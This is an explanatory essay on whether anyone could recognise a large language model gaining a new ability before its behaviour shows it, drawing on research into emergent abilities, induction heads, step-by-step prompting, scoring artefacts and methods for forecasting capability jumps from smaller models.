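# Would we recognise a large AI model crossing a capability threshold before its behaviour made it obvious?

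## What would it mean to recognise a threshold before behaviour shows it?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its output depends on billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, which an automatic procedure adjusts as the program processes an enormous body of writing. The companies that build these models choose the model's design, the text and the procedure. They do not specify which abilities should result, and they learn what a finished model can do mostly by testing it. Some abilities that could form this way are dangerous, such as guiding a novice through making a weapon. Researchers therefore debate whether anyone could tell that a model has acquired a new ability before its behaviour makes this obvious.

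### How developers make a model

Training starts with pretraining, which produces a base model. The developer feeds the network text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each point the network gives every possible next token a probability. Its error depends on the probability it gave the token that actually came next. If that probability was one in four, the error is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39; if it was one, the error is zero. The average of these errors is the loss, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

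In post-training, developers make the base model usable by training it further on selected examples, or by rewarding outputs they want and penalising those they do not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent improvement to post-training and to extra computation when the model is used. A model can therefore gain an ability well after pretraining ends. It can even do so without any change to its weights, when someone gives it more time or better tools.

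The loss curve plots the loss against the amount of training so far. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment, which lets researchers examine the model as it was then. Neither of these training records lists the model's abilities. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei quotes Chris Olah, his co-founder at the AI company Anthropic, as saying that these systems are "grown more than they are built".

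### Capability and behaviour

Behaviour is what people observe a model doing, in a test or in use. A capability (or ability) is what the model can do under some prompt, with some set of tools or after light further training, whether or not it does it by default. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, define this more exactly, saying that a model can do something if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They put "tried" in inverted commas because they do not assume that a model has intentions. To apply the definition, an evaluator has to choose a set of queries and a condition for success. The condition usually concerns the model's outputs, but they point out that it could also concern the model's internal states while it works on a query. If they are right, evidence about a capability need not come from behaviour alone.

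*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes the same distinction, using "competence" for having an ability and "performance" for showing it. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) reports a mild example of the gap between the two. In 90 trials, its researchers asked three models outright for solutions that do not work by cause and effect, and the models supplied them 80 to 87 per cent of the time. The researchers took this as a sign that the models had the knowledge even where ordinary prompts did not bring it out. They ran these trials as an exploratory check after the main study, so the percentages are only weak evidence.

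Ability is also a matter of degree. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats it as a model's probability of success on a given task. The model has practically no chance on some tasks and reliably solves others, with an unstable zone in between. Even a near-zero chance is hard to confirm. If a model fails all 128 attempts at a task, the usual statistical bound (three divided by the number of attempts) still allows a true success rate of about 2.3 per cent.

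### Three things called a threshold

"Crossing a threshold" can mean that the curve of a model's test scores bends, that something changes inside the network, or that the model reaches a capability level defined in a policy document. Any one of these can happen without the others.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) popularised the idea of a threshold as a bend in a score. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph of score against scale, the score for such an ability stays near chance up to some size and then climbs well above it. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training reached about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations, at 13 billion parameters (weights). Google's LaMDA models made the same jump only at about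 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters, so the position of the bend depends on the model family as well as the ability. Each point on the graph is a separate finished model, so the bend does not show when, during its own training, any one of them learned to add.

A model crosses an internal threshold when it forms a mechanism, meaning a set of connections in the network that carries out a particular computation. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, think the argument about emergence should be settled by asking whether a compact mechanism accounts for the ability, and whether altering that mechanism changes what the model does. In their view, an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence.

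A policy threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has promised to have certain protections in place. Karnofsky (2024) calls it a tripwire in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. Because people decide where to set it, nothing in the network has to change at that point, just as nothing in a car's engine has to change at the speed limit. A test score may pass smoothly through the threshold.

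### The order in which a crossing becomes visible

Copying a repeated sequence is a convenient ability to follow from start to finish, because researchers know in some detail how models do it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, examined 34 transformers (the network design behind most current language models) throughout training. To test copying, researchers give a model a string of random tokens, begin the same string again, and check whether the model can predict the rest. Random strings do not occur in the training text, so the model has to find the answer in its input.

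The mechanism forms first. It uses attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. If the text runs K, 7, R, 2 and later reaches K again, a head in an early layer has already copied into each position a record of the token before it, so the position holding the 7 also records that K came before it. A head in a later layer uses that record to locate the 7 and raises the probability that 7 comes next. Olsson and colleagues call this later head an induction head. They can score every head in a network by how strongly it attends in this way, so running that measurement on a checkpoint can reveal the mechanism without asking the model to copy anything for a user.

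Once the mechanism works, strong elicitation (trying to get the best performance a model is capable of) can bring the ability out. Here, a researcher only has to type in a random string twice. Hardly anyone else would think of doing so, so most people wouldn't see the ability at this point.

A standard test then registers the change. The routine measure in this study was crude. It was the loss on the 50th token of a passage minus the loss on the 500th, which shows how much the model benefits from the extra text in between. The difference was below 0.15 before the change and about 0.4 afterwards, in the same logarithmic units as the loss. This means the extra text multiplied the probability of the right token by less than 1.2 on average before the change, and by about 1.5 afterwards.

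Last, the model copies in ordinary use, without being asked. Olsson and colleagues ran the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter novel through models from before and after the change. The later models were better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had occurred. They were worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs" and they predicted it again.

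The stages depend on one another in this order, but there may be no time between them. In the models Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads formed and the score improved during the same stretch of training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. They could examine the large models at only about 15 points in training, too few to reveal a short gap. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes the same coincidence in a small transformer that had to choose between two labels. Its accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent, then jumped to 99.99 per cent as the circuit formed. For copying, then, there is a clear internal change but no demonstrated lead time between an alarm and the appearance of the ability.

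"Before behaviour made it obvious" can mean three things. It may mean before anyone could elicit the ability at all, in which case only a forecast or an internal signal can help. The sections on forecasting from smaller models and on internal signals cover this case. It may mean before a standard test registers the ability, which is covered in the section on abilities that tests do not show. Or it may mean before the model displays the ability unprompted in use. The phrase has this last sense, the easiest to satisfy, in the sections on the speed of evaluators and red teams (people or other models that search openly for harmful abilities and failures) and on how much testing a crossing requires.

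### What counts as recognition

An alarm should count as recognition only if it is early, correct and specific. Almost everyone in the field expects the next model to be better than the last, so the question would be trivial if that expectation counted.

A warning is early if it comes before the stage in question. If it comes after the crossing, the time between the two is the detection delay. A warning is correct if the ability has formed or does go on to form; otherwise it is a false alarm. An evaluator who warned about every new model would never be late, but the warnings would be useless. A warning is specific if it identifies the ability, roughly how strong it will be, and the model or the point in training, so that somebody could check it and act on it.

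These demands rule out many possible warnings. Wei and colleagues observed that tasks which models cannot yet do are the prime candidates for future emergence, and pointed to dozens of tasks in one large test collection on which even the biggest models scored no better than chance. This is sensible advice on where to look, but it doesn't work as a warning because it doesn't identify which of the tasks will become achievable, or for which model.

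They also describe a specific diagnosis that turned out to be wrong. The developers of GPT-3 found that their largest model, given a single example, did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. They suspected the architecture or the training objective and proposed a different design. Google's later 540-billion-parameter model, PaLM, scored above chance without that redesign.

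Copying may be the best case for a specific alarm. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) finds that the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the length of the text the model has to search, so doubling the length means waiting about four times as long. But the paper derives this for a minimal task in a modified transformer, and it came years after other researchers had identified the mechanism.

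### The sceptical argument and the reply

The argument that recognition will normally come too late runs as follows.

1. Developers choose a model's architecture, data and training algorithm, and the mechanisms behind its abilities then form without anyone specifying them.
2. The loss curve averages over so much text that most single abilities leave no visible mark on it. Copying produced a bump, but Olsson and colleagues remark that the arrival of arithmetic would be "microscopic" there.
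3. A test can register only an ability that someone thought to test for, and nobody has a complete list of what models can do.
4. Failing a test does not prove that the ability is absent, because a better prompt or more attempts might have brought it out. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists it as an open question how one could prove absence without testing every possible input.
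5. Researchers can read an internal signal only once they know which mechanism serves which ability, and they know this for very few. Berti and colleagues note that most of the 137 emergent abilities in the catalogue of Wei and colleagues remain untested for one.
6. So people will usually recognise a new ability only after a model has displayed it.

These premises do not require abilities to appear suddenly. An ability that grew slowly over months would also go unnoticed if nobody was looking for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that current evaluation methods do not reliably identify dangerous capabilities before deployment, which gives the argument some practical support.

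The strongest reply accepts that models grow without a blueprint and that the evidence will mostly be behaviour, but denies that this makes recognition late. A developer needs to notice only the few new abilities that could do grave harm, and people can name those in advance. Karnofsky proposes six, including advising a non-expert on producing a biological weapon and automating AI research. Evaluators can write tests for such abilities before any model has them and run the tests with strong elicitation before release, while red teams search for abilities the list left out. On this view, evaluators and red teams find a new ability within days of getting access to a model, and its appearance in the laboratory serves as the warning because the ability has not yet had any effect in the world.

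Karnofsky also answers the premise that failure proves nothing. He suggests starting with the hardest test one could in principle run, such as having a model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical weapon, and then finding an easier task that any model able to pass the hard test could also do. If a model does badly at the easier task, that is evidence that it lacks the dangerous ability, even though nobody has tried every prompt. The inference depends on the easier task being a true prerequisite, and on the model having failed because it lacked the ability rather than a good prompt. Karnofsky adds that easy tests stop being reassuring once models begin to pass them.

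## Why are new abilities usually named after they appear?

Karnofsky's reply requires people to name a dangerous ability before any model has it. Usually, people have named an ability only after noticing it in a model. Sceptics treat this history as evidence that recognition will keep coming late, but whether they are right depends on why the names came late.

### A definition that works only in retrospect

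In 2022, Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. Applying this definition requires a task that somebody has already thought of, near-chance scores from several smaller models, and a much better score from a larger one. The larger model's score cannot exist until a developer has trained that model, so an ability can be called emergent only after it has appeared.

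Before an ability appears, smaller models' scores give little help in predicting it. Wei and colleagues accept that some abilities may never emerge, however large models become, and near-chance scores look the same whether or not an ability will emerge later.

The label is also provisional, because "absent from smaller models" means absent from the models people had tested, using the methods they knew. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, scored near chance, while a PaLM model with 62 billion did better than chance. They suggest that better training data and differences in design may explain this. The ability to follow written instructions also turned up in smaller models than first reported. One group found that further training on instructions helped only models with 68 billion parameters or more, but another soon got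 similar behaviour from a model of a different design with 11 billion.

Sometimes models are already large enough to benefit from a technique before anyone introduces it. Wei and colleagues also count a technique as an emergent ability if it helps only models above a certain size. One such technique trains a model to write out its working on a "scratchpad" before it answers. This improved eight-digit addition in LaMDA models with as few as 40 million parameters. Developers had built larger language models by 2018, but the scratchpad paper appeared in 2021.

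Wei and colleagues conclude that emergent abilities "cannot be predicted simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models". This follows from their definition, but it rules out only that one method of prediction.

### Few-shot learning in GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, May 2020) presented GPT-3. GPT-3's best-known ability was few-shot learning, in which the user puts some worked examples into the prompt and the model continues the pattern, with no change to its weights. In one test, the model had to recover a word from a string such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". It solved about 8 per cent of these puzzles with only an instruction, 45 per cent with one example and 67 per cent with a hundred.

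GPT-3 only partly supports the hindsight argument, because the researchers expected the general ability to learn from examples. An earlier OpenAI model had shown a weak form of it, answering 4 per cent of questions on one test. The researchers reasoned that if the loss fell smoothly as models grew, this ability might improve strongly too, and they trained GPT-3 to test that hypothesis.

The hypothesis did not specify which tasks would become possible. To find out, the researchers wrote ten arithmetic tests and ran them on models of increasing size. The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions right, and less than 10 per cent of everything else. The largest got every two-digit addition right and 80.2 per cent of the three-digit ones. By the standard set out in the previous section, the hypothesis was an early and correct forecast,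 but not a specific one.

People discovered other abilities of GPT-3 by accident. Matuschak, in *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators*, quotes a press account of a talk by Amodei, a former vice-president at OpenAI. During training, Amodei's colleagues unexpectedly found that the model could speak Italian and write Python. After the release, they learned from a user's tweet that it could also build websites in JavaScript. The anecdote is second-hand, though Amodei was in a position to know.

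### Step-by-step prompting

Step-by-step prompting is a better case for the sceptic, because people changed only the prompt, not the model. In January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues tested it on mathematical word problems in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They started the prompt with eight examples whose answers showed the working. This more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a collection of such problems.

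"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" also tested why models answered better when prompted to write out their working first. The gain disappeared when the model wrote a row of dots instead, so extra computation alone did not explain it. The gain also disappeared when the working came after the answer. Models well below 100 billion parameters wrote fluent but illogical working and did worse than with an ordinary prompt.

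Four months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the worked examples were unnecessary. They replaced them with one sentence, "Let's think step by step". Most of their tests used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI already offered to the public. The table gives some of their results and the PaLM result for eight worked examples.

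| Model and addition to the prompt | Test | Ordinary prompt (% correct) | Step-by-step prompt (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002, one sentence | MultiArith (sums in several steps) | 17.7 | 78.7 |
| text-davinci-002, one sentence | GSM8K | 10.4 | 40.7 |
| text-davinci-002, one sentence | Joining the last letters of four words | 0.2 | 57.6 |
| text-davinci-002, one sentence | CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 68.8 | 64.6 |
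| PaLM, eight worked examples | GSM8K | 17.9 | 56.9 |

The sentence did not help on everyday knowledge, where there is little to work out. Some of the low starting scores also reflect the prompt's format. On a test about flipped coins, changing the phrase that asks for the answer raised the ordinary score from 12.8 to 53.8 per cent. The same change raised the ordinary MultiArith score only to 22.7 per cent, so most of the gain on that test did not come from the format.

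The paper on step-by-step prompting came out a year and a half after the one on GPT-3, so for all that time a public model was much more capable than people had thought. In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Matuschak takes this as a sign that nobody can reliably evaluate a model's capabilities before release.

But the year and a half is how long the ability took to reach the academic literature, and users had found it much earlier. Gwern, an essayist who followed GPT-3 closely, dates the discovery to July 2020. GPT-3 failed at most simple multiplication, but players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on it, could get it to succeed by writing a scene in which a character worked through the problem one step at a time. Enthusiasts discussed this widely, and several academic groups later rediscovered it. In an early example on the forum LessWrong, *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly*,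 one participant recalls that finding the right prompts "was not trivial" and that they almost quit several times.

That puts the detection delay at about two months from the GPT-3 paper. Gwern had publicised the discovery himself, and some players' successes are much weaker evidence than a score on a standard test. We also can't apply the figures for text-davinci-002 to the GPT-3 of 2020, because OpenAI had trained the later version further. Still, ordinary users with a text box found the ability within weeks, though only after the release.

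### Why a smooth loss curve gives no warning

Developers knew quite precisely how much better each larger model would be on average. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argue that particular abilities still come as a surprise, and that this combination is risky. Companies invest because improvement is predictable, but they have difficulty knowing what they will release because particular abilities are not.

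Average loss can be predictable even when individual abilities are not, because a single ability hardly moves the average. Suppose that one token in a million in the training text is the answer to a sum, and that the probability a model gives the right answer rises from one in a thousand to nearly one. The loss on those tokens falls by about 6.9, a large improvement, but the average loss falls by only 0.0000069, which nobody would notice. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than individual days.

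One example is DeepMind's Gopher models, which were given a broad test of knowledge where guessing scores 25 per cent. Every model under 6 billion parameters scored below 30 per cent, and the one with 280 billion scored 60 per cent. Such jumps may be less abrupt than they appear. OpenAI's GPT-3 series had no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so we can't tell how steeply the arithmetic score rose between those sizes. Researchers also disagree about whether the way they score such tests exaggerates the jump, which the next section discusses.

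Ganguli and colleagues also note that people can put any question to a language model, so areas of competence may stay unknown until someone asks. They illustrated this by testing whether models could predict if a criminal defendant would reoffend, a task they think nobody should give to a language model. They used records of more than 7,000 people arrested in a Florida county and prompts from an earlier study of human judges. Their largest model was right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for COMPAS, the commercial risk score that came with the records.

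The model also reproduced the bias in such scores. When the prompt mentioned race, it wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. The sceptic's main point is that nobody had set out to build a model that could do this. However, once the researchers had thought of the question, they needed only public data and existing prompts to answer it.

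### Surprise is a fact about the observer

So far, "new" has meant new to observers. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object to treating this kind of novelty as a property of the model. In the sciences that the term comes from, "emergence" means a reorganisation of a system that allows a shorter description of it. For example, an engineer can predict the flow of water from its pressure and total mass without tracking individual molecules. The change that makes such a description possible may be sudden or gradual, and it counts as emergence whether or not it surprises anyone.

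Before anyone calls an ability emergent, they therefore want evidence both that the model succeeds at the task and that a new, simpler internal representation produces the success. Like Berti and colleagues, they do not think a jump in a score is enough. They give the example of a computer program that suddenly works when the programmer adds its final loop. Nothing has emerged, because the programmer put in every part. Training on vast amounts of human writing might build abilities into a language model in a similar way.

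Few abilities meet this standard. Krakauer and colleagues discuss one candidate, a small transformer that learned from lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal representation of the board. But they note that another study found a large collection of separate rules of thumb, and that there is only weak evidence that the model uses the representation to choose its moves.

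Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, disagrees, arguing that these abilities are emergent in the full scientific sense. Each artificial neuron does simple arithmetic, he argues, and an ability arises from a great many of them acting together, so in practice nobody can predict when a network will gain it. He cites a finding that changing one weight by about one part in ten billion at the start of training can alter the result as much as redrawing all the starting weights.

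If Havlík is right, researchers can't work out a future model's abilities from its individual neurons. Examining a checkpoint is easier, because they only have to find out whether the mechanism is already in the network. On Krakauer and colleagues' account, too, people who name an ability because of a surprising score know when they noticed it, but not when the network changed or whether someone could have seen the change sooner.

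### Abilities that were not new

People looking back can also name a change that never happened. In April 2023 the television programme *60 Minutes* reported that a Google system had picked up Bengali without training in it. James Manyika, a senior Google executive, said on the programme that the system could translate all of Bengali after a small amount of prompting in the language. Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher, soon replied that Google's paper on PaLM listed Bengali among the languages in the training data.

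In March 2024, a user of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus made a similar claim on X, writing that the model had learned Circassian, a North Caucasus language with little text online, from a few thousand translated phrases in the prompt. The user withdrew the claim after finding that Claude could handle Circassian without the phrases.

In both cases the ability was real but not new. The Bengali claim failed because the training data already contained the language. The Circassian claim failed because the user had taken a poor response to earlier prompts as proof that the model lacked the ability, the same error that step-by-step prompting exposed in mathematics. A history of abilities compiled from such announcements would misdate both.

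These errors concern the "before" half of a before-and-after claim, and that half is hard to establish. According to Krakauer and colleagues, calling an ability emergent assumes that it is general and does not rest on memorised text, that simpler models lack it, and that the training data gave no reason to expect it. They find that nobody has conclusively verified any of these assumptions, partly because outsiders seldom know what the training data contained.

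Brown and colleagues made such a check for GPT-3's arithmetic. They searched the training text for 2,000 of their three-digit additions and 2,000 of their subtractions, and found 17 of the additions and two of the subtractions. The model also made mistakes such as forgetting to carry a one, which suggests it was calculating rather than reciting. The check was incomplete because they searched for only two ways of writing each sum, but it supports a claim of novelty much better than the television programme's evidence did.

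### From late naming to late detection

The hindsight argument fails because people may name an ability late even though they could have detected it earlier. Anyone with access to GPT-3 in the summer of 2020 could have discovered step-by-step prompting, and some people did. To find that a model could predict reoffending, someone only had to ask it. Wei and colleagues examined six tasks with a sharp bend and found that even there the loss on the correct answers was improving while the scores were still flat, although they could not use this to predict where the bend would come.

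The catalogue of emergent abilities that Wei and colleagues compiled cannot show what proportion of new abilities come as a surprise, because it includes only abilities that surprised people who had looked at smaller models. By definition, it leaves out abilities that improved steadily, and Brown and colleagues found fairly smooth improvement on most of the tasks they gave to GPT-3.

The argument works only if no available test, forecast or internal measurement would have singled out the ability before the crossing. A history of names cannot establish this, because it is a claim about methods. The history supports the weaker claim that people often do not ask the right question, or ask it with the wrong prompt, which is enough to make late recognition likely in practice. One remedy would be for more people to search earlier and more thoroughly, including for abilities that nobody has yet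 named.

Karnofsky's list of dangerous abilities helps evaluators test for abilities they might otherwise overlook. It helps less when they use the wrong prompt. MultiArith, a test of arithmetic in several steps, dates from 2015, so the task had a name and a test long before GPT-3. An evaluator who ran that test on text-davinci-002 with an ordinary prompt would have recorded 17.7 per cent, and might well have reported that the model could barely do such arithmetic, although adding one sentence to the prompt would have raised the score to 78.7 per cent.

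## Can a crossing be forecast from smaller models or finer scores?

Only a forecast can warn of a crossing before a developer has trained the model. It has to be based on existing models, and if they all score near chance on a task, their scores show no trend to extrapolate. Researchers have tried to get around this problem by scoring the weaker models' answers more finely, training those models further on the task, and using their results on other tests.

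### Scores that hide progress

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that both the flat line and the jump after it come mainly from the scoring. If a correct answer is L tokens long, and a model gets each token right with probability p regardless of mistakes on the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^L. Many tests use exact match, which gives a point only for a perfect answer, so they measure p^L rather than p. The table shows the effect on a ten-token answer.

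| Chance of getting each token right (p) | Average number of wrong tokens in ten | Exact-match score (p^10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

A model in the top row gets half of each answer right, but on a test of a hundred questions it would probably score zero. Someone who saw only the right-hand column would think the model had suddenly learned the task.

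The same arithmetic connects a smooth loss curve to an abrupt score. Since the loss on a token is −log p, the exact-match score on an L-token answer, p^L, is roughly e^(−L × loss). At p = 0.5 the loss is 0.69. Halving the loss raises the score on a ten-token answer from 0.1 to 3 per cent, and halving it twice more raises the score to 42 per cent. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that mistakes on different tokens are not independent. A model that has worked out a sum correctly tends to get all its digits right, which makes the true score higher than p^L.

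Multiple-choice tests also hide progress, because they usually give a point only if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option. A model that raises its probability for the right option from 5 to 45 per cent still scores nothing if it gives 50 per cent to a wrong one.

To test the argument, Schaeffer and colleagues asked four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Under exact match, the score jumped with size when the answer had four or five digits. They then rescored the same answers by counting how many tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct them, and the score improved smoothly with size. When they added more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance under exact match.

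Schaeffer and colleagues also examined the claims of emergence in BIG-Bench, a large shared collection of tests. Over 92 per cent of the claimed cases used either exact match or the multiple-choice rule, although the collection has 39 preferred ways of scoring. That figure would be high anyway if most testers used those two rules. The rescoring of Google's LaMDA models is better evidence. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced apparent jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps, by choosing scores that gave no partial credit. So the choice of score can create an apparent jump, but these results don't prove that it created every jump reported.

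### Why a smooth score does not remove the surprise

For many real tasks, exact match is the right measure. A payment does not reach its recipient if one digit of the account number is wrong, and a program with one wrong line may not run. If a job has ten necessary steps and a model's success rate on each rises from 80 to 99 per cent, the model goes from completing about one job in nine to about nine in ten. This jump in usefulness is real even if the underlying change is smooth. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) rejects a change of score as a solution because a smoother score does not explain the sudden rise in the one that evaluators care about. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) adds that the measure relevant to policy may itself be discontinuous.

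Some jumps also remain under finer scores. Snell and colleagues plotted the probability that models gave to the right answer on CommonsenseQA and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and the curves still bent.

The smooth measure is still useful for forecasting. A forecaster can estimate per-token accuracy, p, in small models, extrapolate it to a larger one and convert the result into an exact-match score. But the conversion magnifies errors. If the forecast for p is 0.9 and the true value is 0.95, the predicted score on ten-token answers is about 35 per cent, while the model's actual score is about 60 per cent.

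Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and educator, draws a more comforting conclusion in *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI’s Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*. He compares exact match to a combination lock with ten digits, and reasons that if the underlying abilities grow gradually, people who keep testing and red-teaming will have "plenty of time" to spot problems. But gradual improvement can still be fast. Accuracy on each digit might take five years to rise from 0.8 to 0.99, or it might rise that much with a single new model. Testers would also need to record how many digits were correct, because recording only whether the lock opened would give them no warning.

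### Counting rare successes

Hu and colleagues kept the exact-match score but measured it far more finely. Their method, PassUntil, has a model answer the same question repeatedly until it has succeeded once or twice or made about 100,000 attempts. The number of successes divided by the number of attempts estimates the model's chance of success. A model that succeeds once in 20,000 attempts would almost certainly score zero on an ordinary test, but PassUntil would estimate its chance of success at 0.005 per cent.

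They then needed a curve to extrapolate. If the loss on each token of the answer falls as a power of the number of parameters, N, the chance of success should be about e^(−cN^−α), where c and α are constants that depend on the task. This is essentially the formula of Schaeffer and colleagues. Plotting log(−log(success)) against log N turns the curve into a straight line, which a forecaster can fit to the small models and extend to a larger one.

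Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, one on computer code and one on a mixture of code and general text. In each series, they used the models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the test results of the model with 2.4 billion. The tests included HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and Emoji Movie, which asks for the film that a row of emoji stands for. One forecast fitted a single line to the results on the whole test. Another fitted a separate line to each question, using the loss on the correct answer where the small models succeeded too rarely to measure a success rate.

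| Test and training text | Actual success rate (%) | Forecast from the whole test (%) | Forecast question by question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code only | 5.990 | 6.550 | 5.987 |
| HumanEval, mixture | 4.279 | 5.191 | 4.402 |
| Date Understanding, mixture | 0.346 | 0.377 | 0.352 |
| Emoji Movie, mixture | 0.261 | 0.238 | 0.311 |

The question-by-question forecast for HumanEval was off by only 0.05 per cent of the true value, the figure in the paper's summary. The error for Emoji Movie, the task in the table that researchers usually cite as emergent, was about 19 per cent, and there the cruder forecast did better. The forecasts also extended only to a model with 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest model used to make them. Because the amount of training text grew with model size, the target model took about 2.6 times as much compute (the number of arithmetic operations in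 training). It still failed at least 94 per cent of the time on every test in the table. Hu and colleagues therefore showed that very low success rates rise in an orderly way, but they did not forecast a change from failure to competence.

Some tasks did not follow the straight line. On five of eight tasks that require a model to pick up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt, success rose faster and faster relative to the line. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded even with 100,000 attempts, so the curves had gaps. A forecaster who trusted the straight line on those five tasks would expect the ability too late, which is worse than expecting it too early if the ability is dangerous.

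This acceleration cannot come from tasks having many steps either. Hu and colleagues prove that if every step follows the line at its own rate, the slowest step eventually limits the whole task, so progress slows relative to the line. They suggest instead that a network may contain several mechanisms for one task, and that one that is weak in small models may improve faster and take over in large ones. Assuming two such mechanisms gave a better fit to the accelerating curves, but Hu and colleagues made this fit after seeing the curves and did not look inside the networks. If they are right, a forecaster studying small models may see only the mechanism that stops mattering in larger ones.

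PassUntil needs a task that a computer can mark, since no human could grade 100,000 answers to each question. It also needs a task on which guessing almost never succeeds. On a test with four options, random guessing scores 25 per cent, which hides the small improvements the method is meant to detect.

### Training weaker models on the task

Snell and colleagues worked on the harder case, in which every available model scores near chance. They found that fine-tuning (further training on examples of one task) makes the jump in scores appear in weaker models, and that more examples make it appear in weaker models still. They used this pattern to predict when the jump would come without fine-tuning.

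They measure a model's strength by its pretraining loss. Their curve for the score stays flat until the loss falls to some value E, then rises in a straight line as the loss falls further. Fine-tuning the same checkpoints on different numbers of examples, D, gives a different E for each D. They fit these values with the formula E = k(log D)^α + C, where k, α and C are constants, and extrapolate to the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt. The resulting E is their forecast of the loss at which the prompted model's score will start to rise.

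To check the method, the researchers used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open model with 3 billion parameters, to forecast the bend already seen in its 7 and 13 billion parameter versions. They tested it on MMLU, CommonsenseQA, GSM8K (mathematical word problems) and CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical. On all four, the forecast loss at the bend was within 0.1 of the actual loss. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked. It could forecast a bend at up to 4.3 times the compute of the strongest model used in the forecast on MMLU, 3.9 times on GSM8K, 2.3 times on CoLA and only 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA.

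An error of 0.1 in the loss can correspond to a large error in model size. Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a hard programming test on which Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved at most 0.16 per cent of problems. They put the bend about 0.15 below the loss of the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. On the LLaMA 2 curve, that corresponds to about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). Testing this forecast would require a much larger model trained on the same text.

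Snell and colleagues chose four tests on which they knew that larger models had improved, so they could measure how accurately their method predicts when a jump will come, but not how often it predicts a jump that never comes. They also do not know why fine-tuning makes the jump appear in weaker models. Fine-tuning may speed up a change inside the network, or it may bring out an ability that is already there, in which case the weaker model had arguably crossed the threshold before the forecast was made.

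### Predicting one test from others

Developers rarely release enough models of one kind to draw a good curve, but many models of different kinds are public. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) combines the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. It reduces each model's scores to three numbers by finding combinations of scores that vary together. These three numbers capture about 97 per cent of the variation. The first is close to a general average and accounts for nearly 80 per cent by itself. The others mainly reflect reasoning and programming.

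Within each family, these three numbers rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, though families differ in how much compute they need to reach a given level. Ruan and colleagues used an S-shaped curve to predict a model's score on another task from the three numbers. They fitted the curve to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, then tested it on the 30 trained with more. Four of the tasks, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words, came from Wei and colleagues' catalogue of emergent abilities. With so many models on the graph, the supposed jumps on these tasks turned out to be steep but smooth curves. Curves fitted to the weaker models using the three numbers predicted where the rise would occur much more accurately than curves using compute alone.

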